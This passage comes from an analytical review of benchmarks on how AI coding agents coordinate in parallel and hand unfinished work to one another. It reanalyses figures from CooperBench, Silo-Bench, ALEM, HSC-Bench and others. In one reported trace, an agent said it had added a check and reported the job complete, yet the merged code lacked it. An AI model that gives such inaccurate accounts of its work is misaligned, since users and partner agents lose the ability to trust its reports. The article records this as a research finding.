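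Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents never discussed the default value, but by their own account both values appeared in the messages. The agents didn't compare them, though doing so would have taken one reply.

The instructions may have encouraged this neglect. They required the agents to prevent merge conflicts, give exact line numbers and divide each file into ranges that did not overlap, but did not cover default values or the behaviour of the combined features. Khatua and colleagues revised the instructions several times and report only marginal improvements from better wording, but the revisions dealt with overlapping edits, late coordination and missing status reports. An instruction to confirm shared behaviour before writing code might have more effect.

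### Why pairs failed in 50 traces

To find the causes of failure, the researchers read 50 traces of failed pairs and assigned each to one of three groups:

- Expectation accounted for 42%. One agent had clearly announced its work, but its partner carried on as if that work would not exist. In one run, both agents described their changes to a file of prompts, and the merge failed because one of them had not allowed for the other's code.
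- Commitment accounted for 32%. An agent promised something and did not deliver it. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the job complete, but the merged code did not contain the check.
- Communication accounted for 26%. An agent left out necessary information or did not answer. One asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got a reply.

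The ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 50 traces. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 29% to 56% for expectation and from 16% to 40% for communication. The three shares also add up to 100%, so they leave out ordinary coding mistakes, even though a GPT-5 agent working alone fails more than half of the tasks. The percentages are therefore safer to treat as shares of coordination problems than as shares of all failures.

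Broken promises were hard to catch because the agents worked in isolation. An agent told "I added the check" could not open its partner's files to verify it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant line of code into the message, so the partner at least has something exact to build on. In the successful runs, they found agents that did something similar by naming exact line ranges or by proposing two complete plans and asking the partner to choose.

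### Testing patches separately and together

CooperBench cannot always tell a clash between two patches from a patch that was broken from the start. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, separate the two by grading each patch alone and then grading the same patches together, always with the same combined set of tests. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of tests that fail with each patch alone, and F₁₂ is the set that fails with both, their measure of interference is

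Δ = |F₁₂ \ (F₁ ∪ F₂)|,

which is the number of tests that fail only in combination.

In one example, two programmers change a shop's price service. One adds a cache, a quickly accessible copy of recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear the old copy. The other adds a function that updates many prices at once in the database. Git merges the two patches without reporting a conflict because they change different lines. But after a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, customers still see 100 because the new function doesn't clear the cache.

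Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks around 12 real functions in Django, a Python framework for websites. In each task, a script renamed a function, added a required input or altered what it returned. A GPT-5.5 agent, which could not see this change, wrote new code that used the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent first received a short message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) recovered.

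A message can therefore prevent most of these failures if it is accurate, complete and early enough. Xia and colleagues generated their messages from the script and did not test messages that agents wrote during the work. In CooperBench, by contrast, the agents had to work out what their partner needed to know while both patches were still changing.

The 97% does not measure how often parallel work goes wrong in practice. In 834 runs on 417 pairs of real changes from Django's history, agents produced only one case of interference. Human developers had probably made those changes compatible before accepting them, so the history contains few unresolved conflicts. CooperBench likewise contains conflicts that its designers added deliberately. Measuring how often conflicts normally occur would require records of agents working in parallel, taken before anyone reviews or repairs the code.

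Xia and colleagues at first ran only its own task's tests on each patch, but ran both tasks' tests on the merged code. A patch that broke the other task's test even before merging therefore looked like a coordination failure. Almost all the apparent interference in the real changes disappeared when they used the same tests throughout and discarded the agents' edits to test files.

### From two agents to four

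In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. They attribute the drop to the growing burden of coordination.

Larger teams may have succeeded less often because they had more to get right. The description of the experiment leaves out what the third and fourth agents had to do, but presumably each added one feature. If failures are independent and each feature succeeds with probability q, the two-agent success rate gives q² = 0.686, so q ≈ 0.83. All three features would then succeed in about 57% of runs (q³), and all four in about 47% (q⁴), even with no increase in coordination problems. The observed rates are about 10 and 17 percentage points lower.

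Problems with coordination could explain this remainder. The number of pairs of patches that can clash grows from one to three to six. If each feature succeeds 89% of the time and each pair of patches is compatible 88% of the time, the expected rates are roughly 70%, 48% and 29%, close to the observed ones. But three data points cannot establish this model, because two are enough to set its two probabilities.

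Even the remaining decline is uncertain because the experiment used only 46 tasks. The observed 68.6% for pairs is compatible with a true success rate of 55%, which under independence would predict 30% for four agents. None of the three published percentages corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 46, so it is unclear how many runs each is based on. The tasks were also unusually easy, since pairs solved 68.6% of them while no model's pairs solved even 30% of the full benchmark. The experiment shows that larger teams completed fewer of these tasks, but not how much of the decline came from poor coordination.

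### Newer models on shared code

The five models in the original CooperBench experiment date from 2025. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a news article from June 2026, still presented the result as a general finding about AI agents. By then the project had also tested agents running on a newer model, GPT-5.5, in a report dated 23 May (CooperBench, 2026).

The CooperBench documentation describes an option that lets two agents share code through git as they work, in addition to sending the standard messages. Sharing code lets an agent check whether its partner has kept a promise, but it also led to a new kind of failure, in which both agents pulled in each other's work and kept only one feature's solution. The report gives a 32% rate of identical patches from this failure.

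In another arrangement, a lead agent combined the work. Conflicts arose in 79% of cases, and the lead resolved most of them. Of the remaining failures, 87% involved a partial or broken integration. According to the project, the bottleneck in both arrangements was combining the code rather than writing it. These percentages describe how the runs failed, so they don't establish whether the coordination gap is smaller than it was with GPT-5.

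Results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that decentralized agents still pass fewer tasks than a single agent on a different set of software tasks. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares the two on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which it divides into "contradictory" and "complementary" tasks. Averaged over 79 tasks in nine repositories, the single agent passed 64% of the contradictory tasks and the decentralized agents passed 47%. On complementary tasks, the rates were 88% and 78%.

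Each repository contributes only one to nine tasks per category, so results for single repositories are noisy. In two cases, the decentralized agents beat the single-agent rate that the study uses as a ceiling. The averages are more informative and indicate that, even for a recent model, how far a team falls behind a single agent depends on how the pieces of work relate to each other.

### When each agent holds part of the data

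In CooperBench, a single agent can do the whole task if it receives both descriptions. Other benchmarks give each agent a piece of the data that no other agent has, so no agent can work out the answer alone.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) created 30 such puzzles for *Silo-Bench* and tested teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents. Combining these with three models and three ways of communicating gave 1,620 experiments. The agents could write to chosen partners, broadcast to everyone or use shared files. They worked in rounds, and messages sent in one round arrived in the next.

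The puzzles have three levels. At level I, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others, for example, to find the largest number in the data set. At level II, agents mostly need results from their neighbours, for example, to calculate a running total across several lists. At level III, any agent may need data from any other, for example, to sort all the numbers. The table shows the success rates of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, in teams of up to ten.

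| Level | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, collecting results | 85.0% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| II, exchange between neighbours | 61.7% | 55.3% | 28.3% |
| III, exchange among all agents | 36.2% | 17.2% | 10.0% |

The averages for larger teams fell further, to 18.1% with 100 agents, but the decline was already considerable among small teams. The amount of data per agent stayed constant, so larger teams also faced larger problems. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues gave a single agent all the data and calculated the relative coordination cost,

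1 − (team's success rate) / (single agent's success rate).

For GPT-OSS-120B at level III, a single agent solved 80.0% of the problems made for two agents, while pairs solved 41.0%, or 49% fewer. On the problems made for ten agents, the single agent solved 60.0% and the team solved 9.0%, or 85% fewer. These figures may be unreliable because the paper reports inconsistent results for this model. Its pairs average 62% over the three levels in this comparison, but 34.4% elsewhere in the paper.

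The scoring is also harsher on teams, because a team succeeds only if every member submits the right answer. If each of ten agents were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right in only about 60% of runs. A user who needed only one answer could have one agent give it, and might find the team much more useful than its score suggests.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange enough information but fail to combine it. They base this partly on DeepSeek-V3.1's results at level I, where its partial score was 88.0% but its success rate was 62.0%. The partial score at this level is the fraction of agents whose answers were close enough to the correct one. The difference therefore shows that many agents were right, or nearly right, when the team failed, but not that the failing agents had all the data.

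The trace analysis gives better, though mixed, evidence that agents fail to combine what they know. Of 301 runs with various team sizes, 153 succeeded. In 112 runs, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others. In 90, the agents submitted different answers, and in 86, an agent received all the data but still calculated the wrong result. Some runs had more than one of these problems. The 86 runs clearly support the conclusion, but the most common problem was that agents answered before they had enough information.

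In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on sorting a list. Each agent sees one segment, and the team has to agree on the order of the whole list through broadcasts, direct messages or a shared data store. Success falls sharply as agents are added. The agents lose track of the shared state, follow different conventions and do not stop consistently. In a team of three, different conventions could mean that two agents number the positions from zero and the third from one, so correctly sorted segments end up in the wrong places.

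The researchers also tested a remedy called CAMOC, in which agents exchange basic facts about their data at the start and verify the result before making a single final submission. It improved success substantially, most of all when agents used the shared store. This suggests that some failures occur because agents lack procedures that a harness could supply. The 20 agents in the paper's title are more than a small team. Several researchers worked on both this benchmark and Silo-Bench, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

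### Acting at the same moment

Software agents can usually correct a badly timed edit later, but some joint actions, such as lifting a heavy table, fail if one partner is late. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tests this kind of coordination with ALEM, a survival game in which teams of three agents explore, mine, build, trade and fight. Each team has a warrior, a forager and a miner, and each agent can attempt the others' jobs with a lower chance of success.

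The game generates new coordination tasks for every run. In a synchronous task, two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. Some of these tasks give no reward for acting alone, while others give a small, safe reward for acting alone and a larger one for acting as a group. In a handover task, one agent starts an action, such as mining a rock, and another must complete it within a short time. Both agents remain active throughout, unlike in a handoff where one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

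Each team receives a base score for ordinary achievements and a coordination score for joint ones, both as percentages of the maximum possible reward. The total score combines the two. The table shows results for the hardest setting.

| Team of three | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
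| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Agents trained on the game for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

The average of about 6% includes small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored below 1%. Gemini's coordination score was close to that of agents trained specifically for the game and nearly as high as the human team's. However, the humans played only one session at this difficulty and reached their score in 455 of the 10,000 available steps, so their score is not an upper limit. The results include no language models released since early 2026.

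GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of why separate scores are useful. It had the second-highest base score of the language models, but smaller models such as Gemma 4 26B coordinated better. Its agents traded with each other more than any other team's did, but this frequent cooperation did not lead to completed joint tasks.

The synchronous tasks that gave no reward for acting alone were especially hard. Gemini earned 18% of the available reward on them, averaged over all difficulty settings, and the next-best language models earned 9%. Handover tasks were easier because the second agent had some time to respond. In a synchronous task, the agents also have to find the same target and reach suitable positions around it, so a failure may come from poor navigation rather than poor timing.

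Messages made a large difference, unlike in CooperBench. Without them, Gemini's coordination score on the hardest setting fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Their base scores changed much less. Gemini's messages also dealt with timing more often than Gemma's (35.7% against 21.7%). Messages most likely mattered more here than in CooperBench because no program can merge two blows after the agents have struck them at different moments.

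Raising ALEM's difficulty setting shortens the time for handovers and requires all three agents more often. Trained agents did worse as the difficulty rose, but language models averaged about 6% at every setting. Tessera and colleagues infer that most models coordinate too unreliably for the setting to matter. The benchmark is therefore not yet very useful for studying how weaker models respond to rising coordination demands.

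All six mixed-model teams tested had lower coordination scores than the average of their three models when each played with copies of itself. The gap averaged 3.3 percentage points. Five of the six still had higher base scores. Agents running the same model may be better at predicting each other's behavior, but six teams are too few to be sure.

### Separate scores for separate kinds of coordination

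*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides coordination into more specific kinds, and each of its 897 tasks tests one of them. The tasks take place in simulated homes, where teams of two to four agents choose actions such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. Agents may have to divide independent chores, do things in a required order, take turns with a shared tool, or pass objects to each other by way of a surface such as a table.

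Each kind has its own score between 0 and 1, calculated from the record of events in addition to the usual success rate. For sharing a tool, the score is

(1 − c/a) × min(1, M/L),

where a is the number of attempts to use the tool, c is the number of collisions, M is the length of a reference plan and L is the number of steps the team took. If two agents sharing a knife collide in two of ten attempts and take 16 steps instead of 12, they score 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, even if they finish preparing the food.

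To check that the four scores measure different things, Chen and colleagues applied them all to the same GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Correlations between the scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, so doing well on one barely predicted doing well on the others. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, those with strong overall results were not necessarily equally strong on all four scores. Teams with a central planner did better than teams whose members decided separately, and simple messages closed only part of the gap. Performance fell as teams grew from two to four agents, especially with weaker open-weight models. Removing the images hardly affected performance, which suggests that the main difficulty was planning rather than visual perception.

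The scores can still reward a team that does very little. For passing objects, the score is

1 − min(1, (o + w)/h),

where h is the number of successful transfers, o is the number of times the intermediate surface overflowed and w is the number of times an agent waited at an empty one. A team that should move six objects but moves two smoothly and then stops gets a perfect 1. Chen and colleagues accordingly say that the coordination score and the success rate need to be read together.

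## Handing unfinished work from one agent to another

Unlike the partners in CooperBench and ALEM, an agent that takes over unfinished work usually can't ask its predecessor anything. In the date repair, the checker might receive four things from the coder:

- The files include the corrected function and one of the two calling files.
- The history shows which commands the coder ran and what came back.
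- The commitments include the agreement that an empty date returns a blank value, and any instruction to leave the customer records alone.
- Knowledge of failed attempts might include the fact that skipping undated records broke the monthly totals.

The files survive on disk. Everything else passes only if an agent writes it down or the harness keeps the trace.

A message between two working agents is not a handoff, because the sender keeps its own task. Delegating a fresh subtask isn't one either, since the worker needs a good brief but has no half-finished work to understand. (Briefs have losses of their own: in TeamBench, a benchmark with separate Planner and Executor roles, details of the specification go missing between the two.)

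An agent that resumes its own compressed history is harder to classify. When a run outgrows what a model can read at once, the harness may replace older steps with a summary, and the same agent carries on. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, counts this as a handoff too, because a short text replaces the experience in both cases. A handoff between agents also changes who does the work, and can bring a different model, role or set of tools. Separating the two cases lets researchers ask whether a loss comes from changing the agent or from shortening the text.

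Some systems hand over work deliberately. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) describes Engram, in which each agent stores its results in an archive and a new agent with an empty context continues from a digest of them. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a test of making software faster, includes a small pilot of a similar handover. A second session of the same agent, starting from the changed files and a handover document, raised the score by 38% on one task and 79% on another. The pilot did not compare this with one longer session or with a restart without the document, so the extra working time may explain the whole gain.

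### The Handoff Debt protocol

KC and Budathoki call the agent that starts a task the predecessor, the agent that continues it the successor, and the successor's run a takeover. Handoff debt is the extra work a successor does because it inherited too little information. They measure it by counting agent events (each action or observation is one event) and prompt tokens (the text the model reads, totaled over all its turns).

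They took 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks rated at 15 minutes to four hours of work and had Qwen3.6-27B start each one. They froze the repository at up to three points: after the first change to the source code (75 cases), after the first test result that followed (75), and after the first change made once a test had failed (31). This gave 181 interruption points. From each, a successor started with the same files and the original task, under one of four views of the earlier work:

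- Repository only adds nothing.
- Raw trace adds the complete log of the predecessor's events.
- Summary notes add a free-form summary, which the predecessor's model wrote from the log.
- Structured notes add a form with fixed fields. A program fills in facts such as the changed files and the last test command, and the predecessor's model fills in the rest, such as what remains uncertain, what may need undoing and what to do next.

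The successors were Qwen3.6-27B itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B. The experiment had 2,172 runs, one for each combination of 181 points, four views and three successors. The instructions always warned that the task might already be solved and told the successor to check any notes against the files.

| Successor | View | Solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
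| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| Qwen | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74 million |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30 million |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32 million |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32 million |
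| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| Devstral | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Every kind of record reduced effort, with median events falling by 20 to 59% and prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. The median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the raw trace, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of notes. The trace still reduced total prompt tokens because the model rereads its history at every turn, and successors with the trace took fewer turns.

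The token counts leave out the tokens used to write the notes, but including them would hardly change the result. Writing the notes requires reading the trace once, which takes perhaps 20,000 tokens, while the notes saved the successor more than 400,000 even in the least favourable case. The savings also held up when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the takeovers three times each, and in a larger study of 6,120 runs in which all three models each served as predecessor.

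The gains in solved tasks were smaller and less consistent. With the raw trace, they ranged from 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. With notes, Devstral gained about 10 points, but the gains for Qwen and Gemma were too small to rule out chance. KC and Budathoki made nine such comparisons without correcting for their number, and only Devstral's three gains remain significant under the usual strict correction. Even these are somewhat less certain than the analysis suggests, because it treats two or three interruptions of the same task as independent cases.

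### Repairs that were already finished

At 61 of the 181 interruption points, the frozen repository already passed the official tests. Another 110 needed completion, and at the remaining 10 the predecessor had broken something that used to work. A successor that changed nothing would therefore have scored 33.7%, compared with 34.3% for Devstral when it was given only the files.

The published percentages convert into the following counts.

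| Successor | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished repairs completed, of 110 | | | | |
| Qwen | 26 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| Gemma | 19 | 26 | 17 | 18 |
| Devstral | 15 | 27 | 18 | 23 |
| Finished repairs left intact, of 61 | | | | |
| Qwen | 54 | 57 | 56 | 58 |
| Gemma | 58 | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Devstral | 47 | 58 | 60 | 57 |

Summary notes let Devstral solve 17 more tasks overall, but 13 of these were repairs that were already finished and that it would otherwise have broken. Only three were unfinished repairs that it completed. Across all three successors, the raw trace raised the number of completed repairs from 60 to 83 out of 330, compared with 66 for summary notes and 70 for structured notes. Gemma completed slightly fewer repairs with either kind of notes than without them. Such notes evidently save a successor work, but there is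 little evidence that they help it finish a repair it could not otherwise finish.

KC and Budathoki don't report the savings in effort separately for finished and unfinished repairs. Some of the savings may come from successor agents that read that the repair was done, checked it and stopped. That lowers the cost of the run, but it doesn't show that successors continue difficult work more efficiently.

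The structured notes may also contain a hint from the grader. A program fills in a field called "handoff state", which is also the name of the label that separates finished from unfinished repairs. That label depends on the official tests. KC and Budathoki state that the notes include nothing from hidden tests, so the program may have worked the field out from the predecessor's own tests. If there was a hint, it did not help much, since the three successors together preserved 175 finished repairs with structured notes and 176 with summary notes.

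Missing context added the most work where the predecessor had already changed the code once after a failed test. Successors that received only the files at these points needed a median of 122 events with Qwen, 63 with Gemma and 191 with Devstral. The files show what changed but not which test had failed or why the predecessor reacted as it did. In one task from pytest, a Python testing tool, successors with the raw trace or the summary succeeded, while the successor with structured notes failed because the form left it unclear whether the tests had passed. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. Its notes included the name of the relevant test and a warning that the partial fix was doubtful.

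### Stronger and weaker successors

All three models in the Handoff Debt experiment are small enough to run on a single workstation and similar in ability. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested larger differences on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They paired a cheap model with an expensive one from the same company and switched between them after a set number of steps. They tried seven switch points, the latest at the median length of the first model's runs on tasks of similar difficulty. The table shows how many tasks the second model solved when it received the full trace and when it received only the files. The rates for each model alone differ between rows because each row covers only tasks that were still running at the switch.

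| Handoff | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Full trace | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

The first agent's trace helped its successor when the first agent was the stronger model, but hurt when it was the weaker one. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full trace, a task cost $1.61 on average, more than twice the $0.72 for Opus alone. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again would have cost $0.90, and Opus would have solved 79.2% of the tasks, assuming it does as well after a restart as it does from the beginning.

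*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. When GLM-5.3 took over from the smaller Qwen3.8-27B three quarters of the way through, it solved 38.9% with the whole history in its prompt and 53.1% with the history in a log file it could search. When Qwen3.8-27B took over from Kimi K3 30% of the way through, it did better with the history in its prompt (69.9% against 56.6%).

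Handoff Debt's finding that the raw trace improves success therefore does not hold for every pair of models. Devstral's gain was the largest, which fits the pattern, because Devstral solved the fewest tasks from the files alone and was probably continuing the work of a more capable model. Which model wrote the history matters even in ordinary conversation. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), one model wrote the early turns and another wrote only the last. On a test of following instructions, the switch changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points compared with using a single model throughout.

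### The two tracks of HSC-Bench

Handoff Debt scores the finished repair and the effort involved, but not whether the successor kept earlier commitments. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) checks this directly with HSC-Bench, a benchmark of 1,039 tasks in two tracks. It compares six receiving models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

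Each model receives the earlier work in one of two short forms, which have the same number of visible tokens. The first is a recent transcript, which contains the last part of the history in its original wording. The second is a set of structured notes that GPT-4.1 wrote from the whole history to record facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

The repository track has 300 tasks based on recorded runs of GPT-5 on real software. After ten actions, the receiving model takes over and names the files and lines that matter for the problem. The score compares its lines with those that human annotators or the benchmark's reference data marked as relevant:

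line-F1 = 2 × correct lines / (predicted lines + reference lines).

In one task, GPT-5.4 named 44 lines, and 41 of them were among the 55 reference lines, so it scored 82/99 ≈ 0.83. Average scores were much lower, ranging across the six models from 0.03 to 0.15 with recent transcripts and from 0.19 to 0.26 with structured notes.

The improvement was largest in the 217 of 300 tasks where the relevant file had appeared early in the run and dropped out of the recent transcript. Structured notes kept the names of 93% of the relevant files that the earlier agent had seen, while recent transcripts kept 13%. This is good evidence against passing on only the latest steps, but it doesn't show that a form with fixed fields is better than other ways of recording the whole run.

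The continuation track has 739 synthetic tasks, in which the receiving model has to act in line with what has already happened. In 205 of them, it keeps a user's earlier choices while other facts change. In 386, it continues work in a simulated order service, where it should not repeat a completed change of address. In 148, it reports on unfinished programming work. Each task has between eight and 17 yes-or-no criteria. If task i has Kᵢ criteria, and cᵢⱼ is 1 when the model meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, its score is

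sᵢ = (cᵢ₁ + cᵢ₂ + … + cᵢKᵢ) / Kᵢ.

Li, Maeda and colleagues report the mean of these scores and the full-pass rate, which is the share of tasks where a model meets every criterion.

| Receiving model | Mean, transcript | Mean, structured | Full pass, transcript | Full pass, structured | Full pass, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
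| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.7 | 89.8 | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 78.0 | 85.8 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

A model that does well on one track may not do well on the other. Gemini nearly matched Claude at finding relevant code but came fifth at continuing the work.

### Mean scores and full passes

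With structured notes, GPT-5.4 averages 92.8 out of 100 but meets every criterion in only 52.1% of tasks. The second figure is much lower because missing a single criterion is enough to fail. For example, a model that meets each of ten criteria 93% of the time, independently, meets all ten in only 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48% of tasks. The stricter figure matters more when a single lapse does harm, such as issuing a second refund, than when it is harmless, such as leaving a label out of a report.

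Structured notes lowered Kimi K2's mean score by 3.3 points but raised its full-pass rate from 27.5% to 36.5%, a gain of 67 tasks. This can happen when some nearly correct answers become perfect and others get much worse. Kimi K2 gained about six points on the conversational tasks and lost more than nine in the order service.

The full-pass rate also depends heavily on the criteria. In a separate check, Li, Maeda and colleagues added one requirement, that the order's status also match in another field of the report. Structured notes then lowered the full-pass rate for every model except GPT-5.4. Claude's gain of 9.1 points became a loss of 9.9, and Kimi's gain of 9.1 became a loss of 5.3. Most of these losses are within the margin of error, so they don't show that structured notes do harm. But they mean Kimi's improvement may come more from the scoring than from how it takes over work.

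Many of the failures have little to do with the handoff. GPT-5.4 passed only 85.3% of the tasks in full even when it received the expected answers. GPT-5, which had produced the earlier history, passed 53.0% when it continued from its own complete record. GPT-5.4 did slightly better from the same record, so the change of agent can't be the main reason nearly half the tasks fail.

### Weak points in the design of HSC-Bench

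The continuation tasks are invented, and the programming ones are scored on the receiving model's written report. The model never edits a file or runs a test. For some criteria, a statement counts as correct if it contains one to three keywords from the expected answer, so a false claim can pass if it includes the right words. Even by this standard, the models adequately reported the earlier test results in only 38.9% of cases with structured notes and 12.6% with transcripts.

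GPT-5.4 is one of the models tested, but it also wrote the candidate tasks, answered trial versions and judged which to keep. Of the 1,130 candidates, 739 were kept. One condition for keeping a task was a good trial score with enough context, which tends to remove tasks that GPT-5.4 does badly on. GPT-5.4 came first on the continuation track, less than two points ahead of Claude, but only fourth with structured notes on the repository track, whose tasks come from existing data. These results are consistent with GPT-5.4 having an advantage on tasks it wrote and filtered, though it could simply be better at this kind of work.

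The screening also removed tasks that a short recent transcript made too easy, which may exaggerate the benefit of structured notes. Several of the models ran with little or no reasoning before they answered, so the figures don't measure their best performance.

The order-service tasks include real actions, and they show that a model can repeat a completed action even when the notes record it correctly. In one task, the notes contained the completed change of address, but Qwen 3.5 Plus made the change again and never submitted its report. Such repeats were rare, with two among the 114 runs in which structured notes contained an explicit record. Structured notes improved models' reporting of completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3%, but didn't make them better at avoiding unnecessary address changes (95.5% and 95.3%).

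HSC-Bench also provides some evidence that structured notes work better than prose. GPT-5.4 averaged 92.8 with structured notes and 87.3 with a summary. The lead shrank to three points when Li, Maeda and colleagues excluded summaries cut off by the length limit and tasks where the notes and summary were written from different information. But most of the criteria require the contents of named fields, which favors notes that already have fields. In Handoff Debt, where the successor had to repair software, neither format was consistently better.

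### Choosing when to hand over

The researchers fixed the moment of the handoff in both benchmarks, but a working team has to choose it, and agents seem to judge it poorly. Li, Jiang and colleagues told three strong models to pass a DeepSWE task to Qwen3.8-27B once the task was ready. They described three signs of readiness: a working draft exists, running it has produced useful feedback, and the remaining work is narrow. Kimi K3 never handed over, GLM-5.3 did so in six of 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in all 113.

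Sol's handoffs lowered the cost per task from $5.32 to $3.75, but they also lowered its success rate from 68.1% to 62.8%. Kimi never acted on the instruction to hand off work, yet it scored 64.6% with the instruction and about 73% without it. The extra instruction may have distracted it, or the difference may be due to chance. A separate program trained to recognise good moments for a handoff did better, cutting costs by an average of 65.9% across 11 pairs of models while largely preserving accuracy. However, that calculation treats models that can run on a user's own computer as free.

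Training a program to decide when to hand off work is difficult because nobody observes what would have happened if it had decided differently. *TACIT-Switch* (2026), which treats escalation to a larger model as a problem of when to stop, points out that "do not hand off" can be the right label either because the smaller model is doing fine or because the task is too hard for the larger model as well.

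### Several handoffs in a row

Neither benchmark follows a task through more than one handoff. Liu followed tasks through multiple handoffs using 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one, a player sees dials, buttons and lamps and has to work out which settings the lamps indicate. Each attempt, or life, ends when the player reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a hidden rule. The score is the number of marks reached, from 0 to 5. A designer's note of at most 300 characters is enough to explain each game, and every model Liu tested scored at least 4.6 when given these notes.

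Liu had one agent play eight lives and remember everything, then compared it with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models, including GPT-6 Astra, learned less in the chain. After eight agents, the chain had reached the level a single agent reached in 2.5 to 4.1 lives.

Two further chains locate the loss. In the record chain, each new agent received the full record of earlier lives. In the rewritten chain, each agent still received 300 characters, but whoever wrote the note could consult the full record. If M, F, C and R are the average scores of the single agent, the record chain, the rewritten chain and the ordinary chain, then

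M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The three parts of the loss come from changing the agent, compressing once, and compressing repeatedly. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell most, it went from 4.24 to 4.29 when the agent changed, to 3.47 with one compression, and to 1.65 with repeated compression. Compressing once therefore lowered the score by 0.82, and repeated compression lowered it by a further 1.82, which is 70% of the loss. Picking the games with the largest losses exaggerates these figures, since some of those losses were probably bad luck. Over all 56 games, the loss was only 0.64, and writing each note from the full record recovered 0.39 of it.

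Liu attributes this to rules that take several lives to discover. An agent that has seen only one life doesn't know which observations matter, so it leaves important ones out of its note, and later agents can't combine them with their own. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open claims did not help (1.57, against 1.65 for an ordinary note), but allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters did (3.83).

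The loss may not be as large in software, where the files preserve much of the progress and notes can be longer. The advice to keep the full trace and write each new note from it, rather than from the previous note, is more likely to apply there.

### False, stale and weakened notes

KC and Budathoki told successors to verify the notes, but they did not plant errors to see whether successors would. HSC-Bench tests whether a model drops a value after the user has changed it, and the models did so about 97% of the time. An announced change is easier to handle than a note that has become outdated without anyone noticing. In the date repair, for example, the coder might have recorded that the second calling file was untouched, and another agent might then have edited it. If the harness loses or cuts off a note, that is a separate fault, because the successor may notice that something is missing.

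In Liu's chains, when a note written by GPT-6.1 Sol contained a false rule, the next note repeated it in 60% of cases and corrected it in only 16%. With GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 49% and 20%. But false rules were uncommon, making up around 5% of the facts in late notes.

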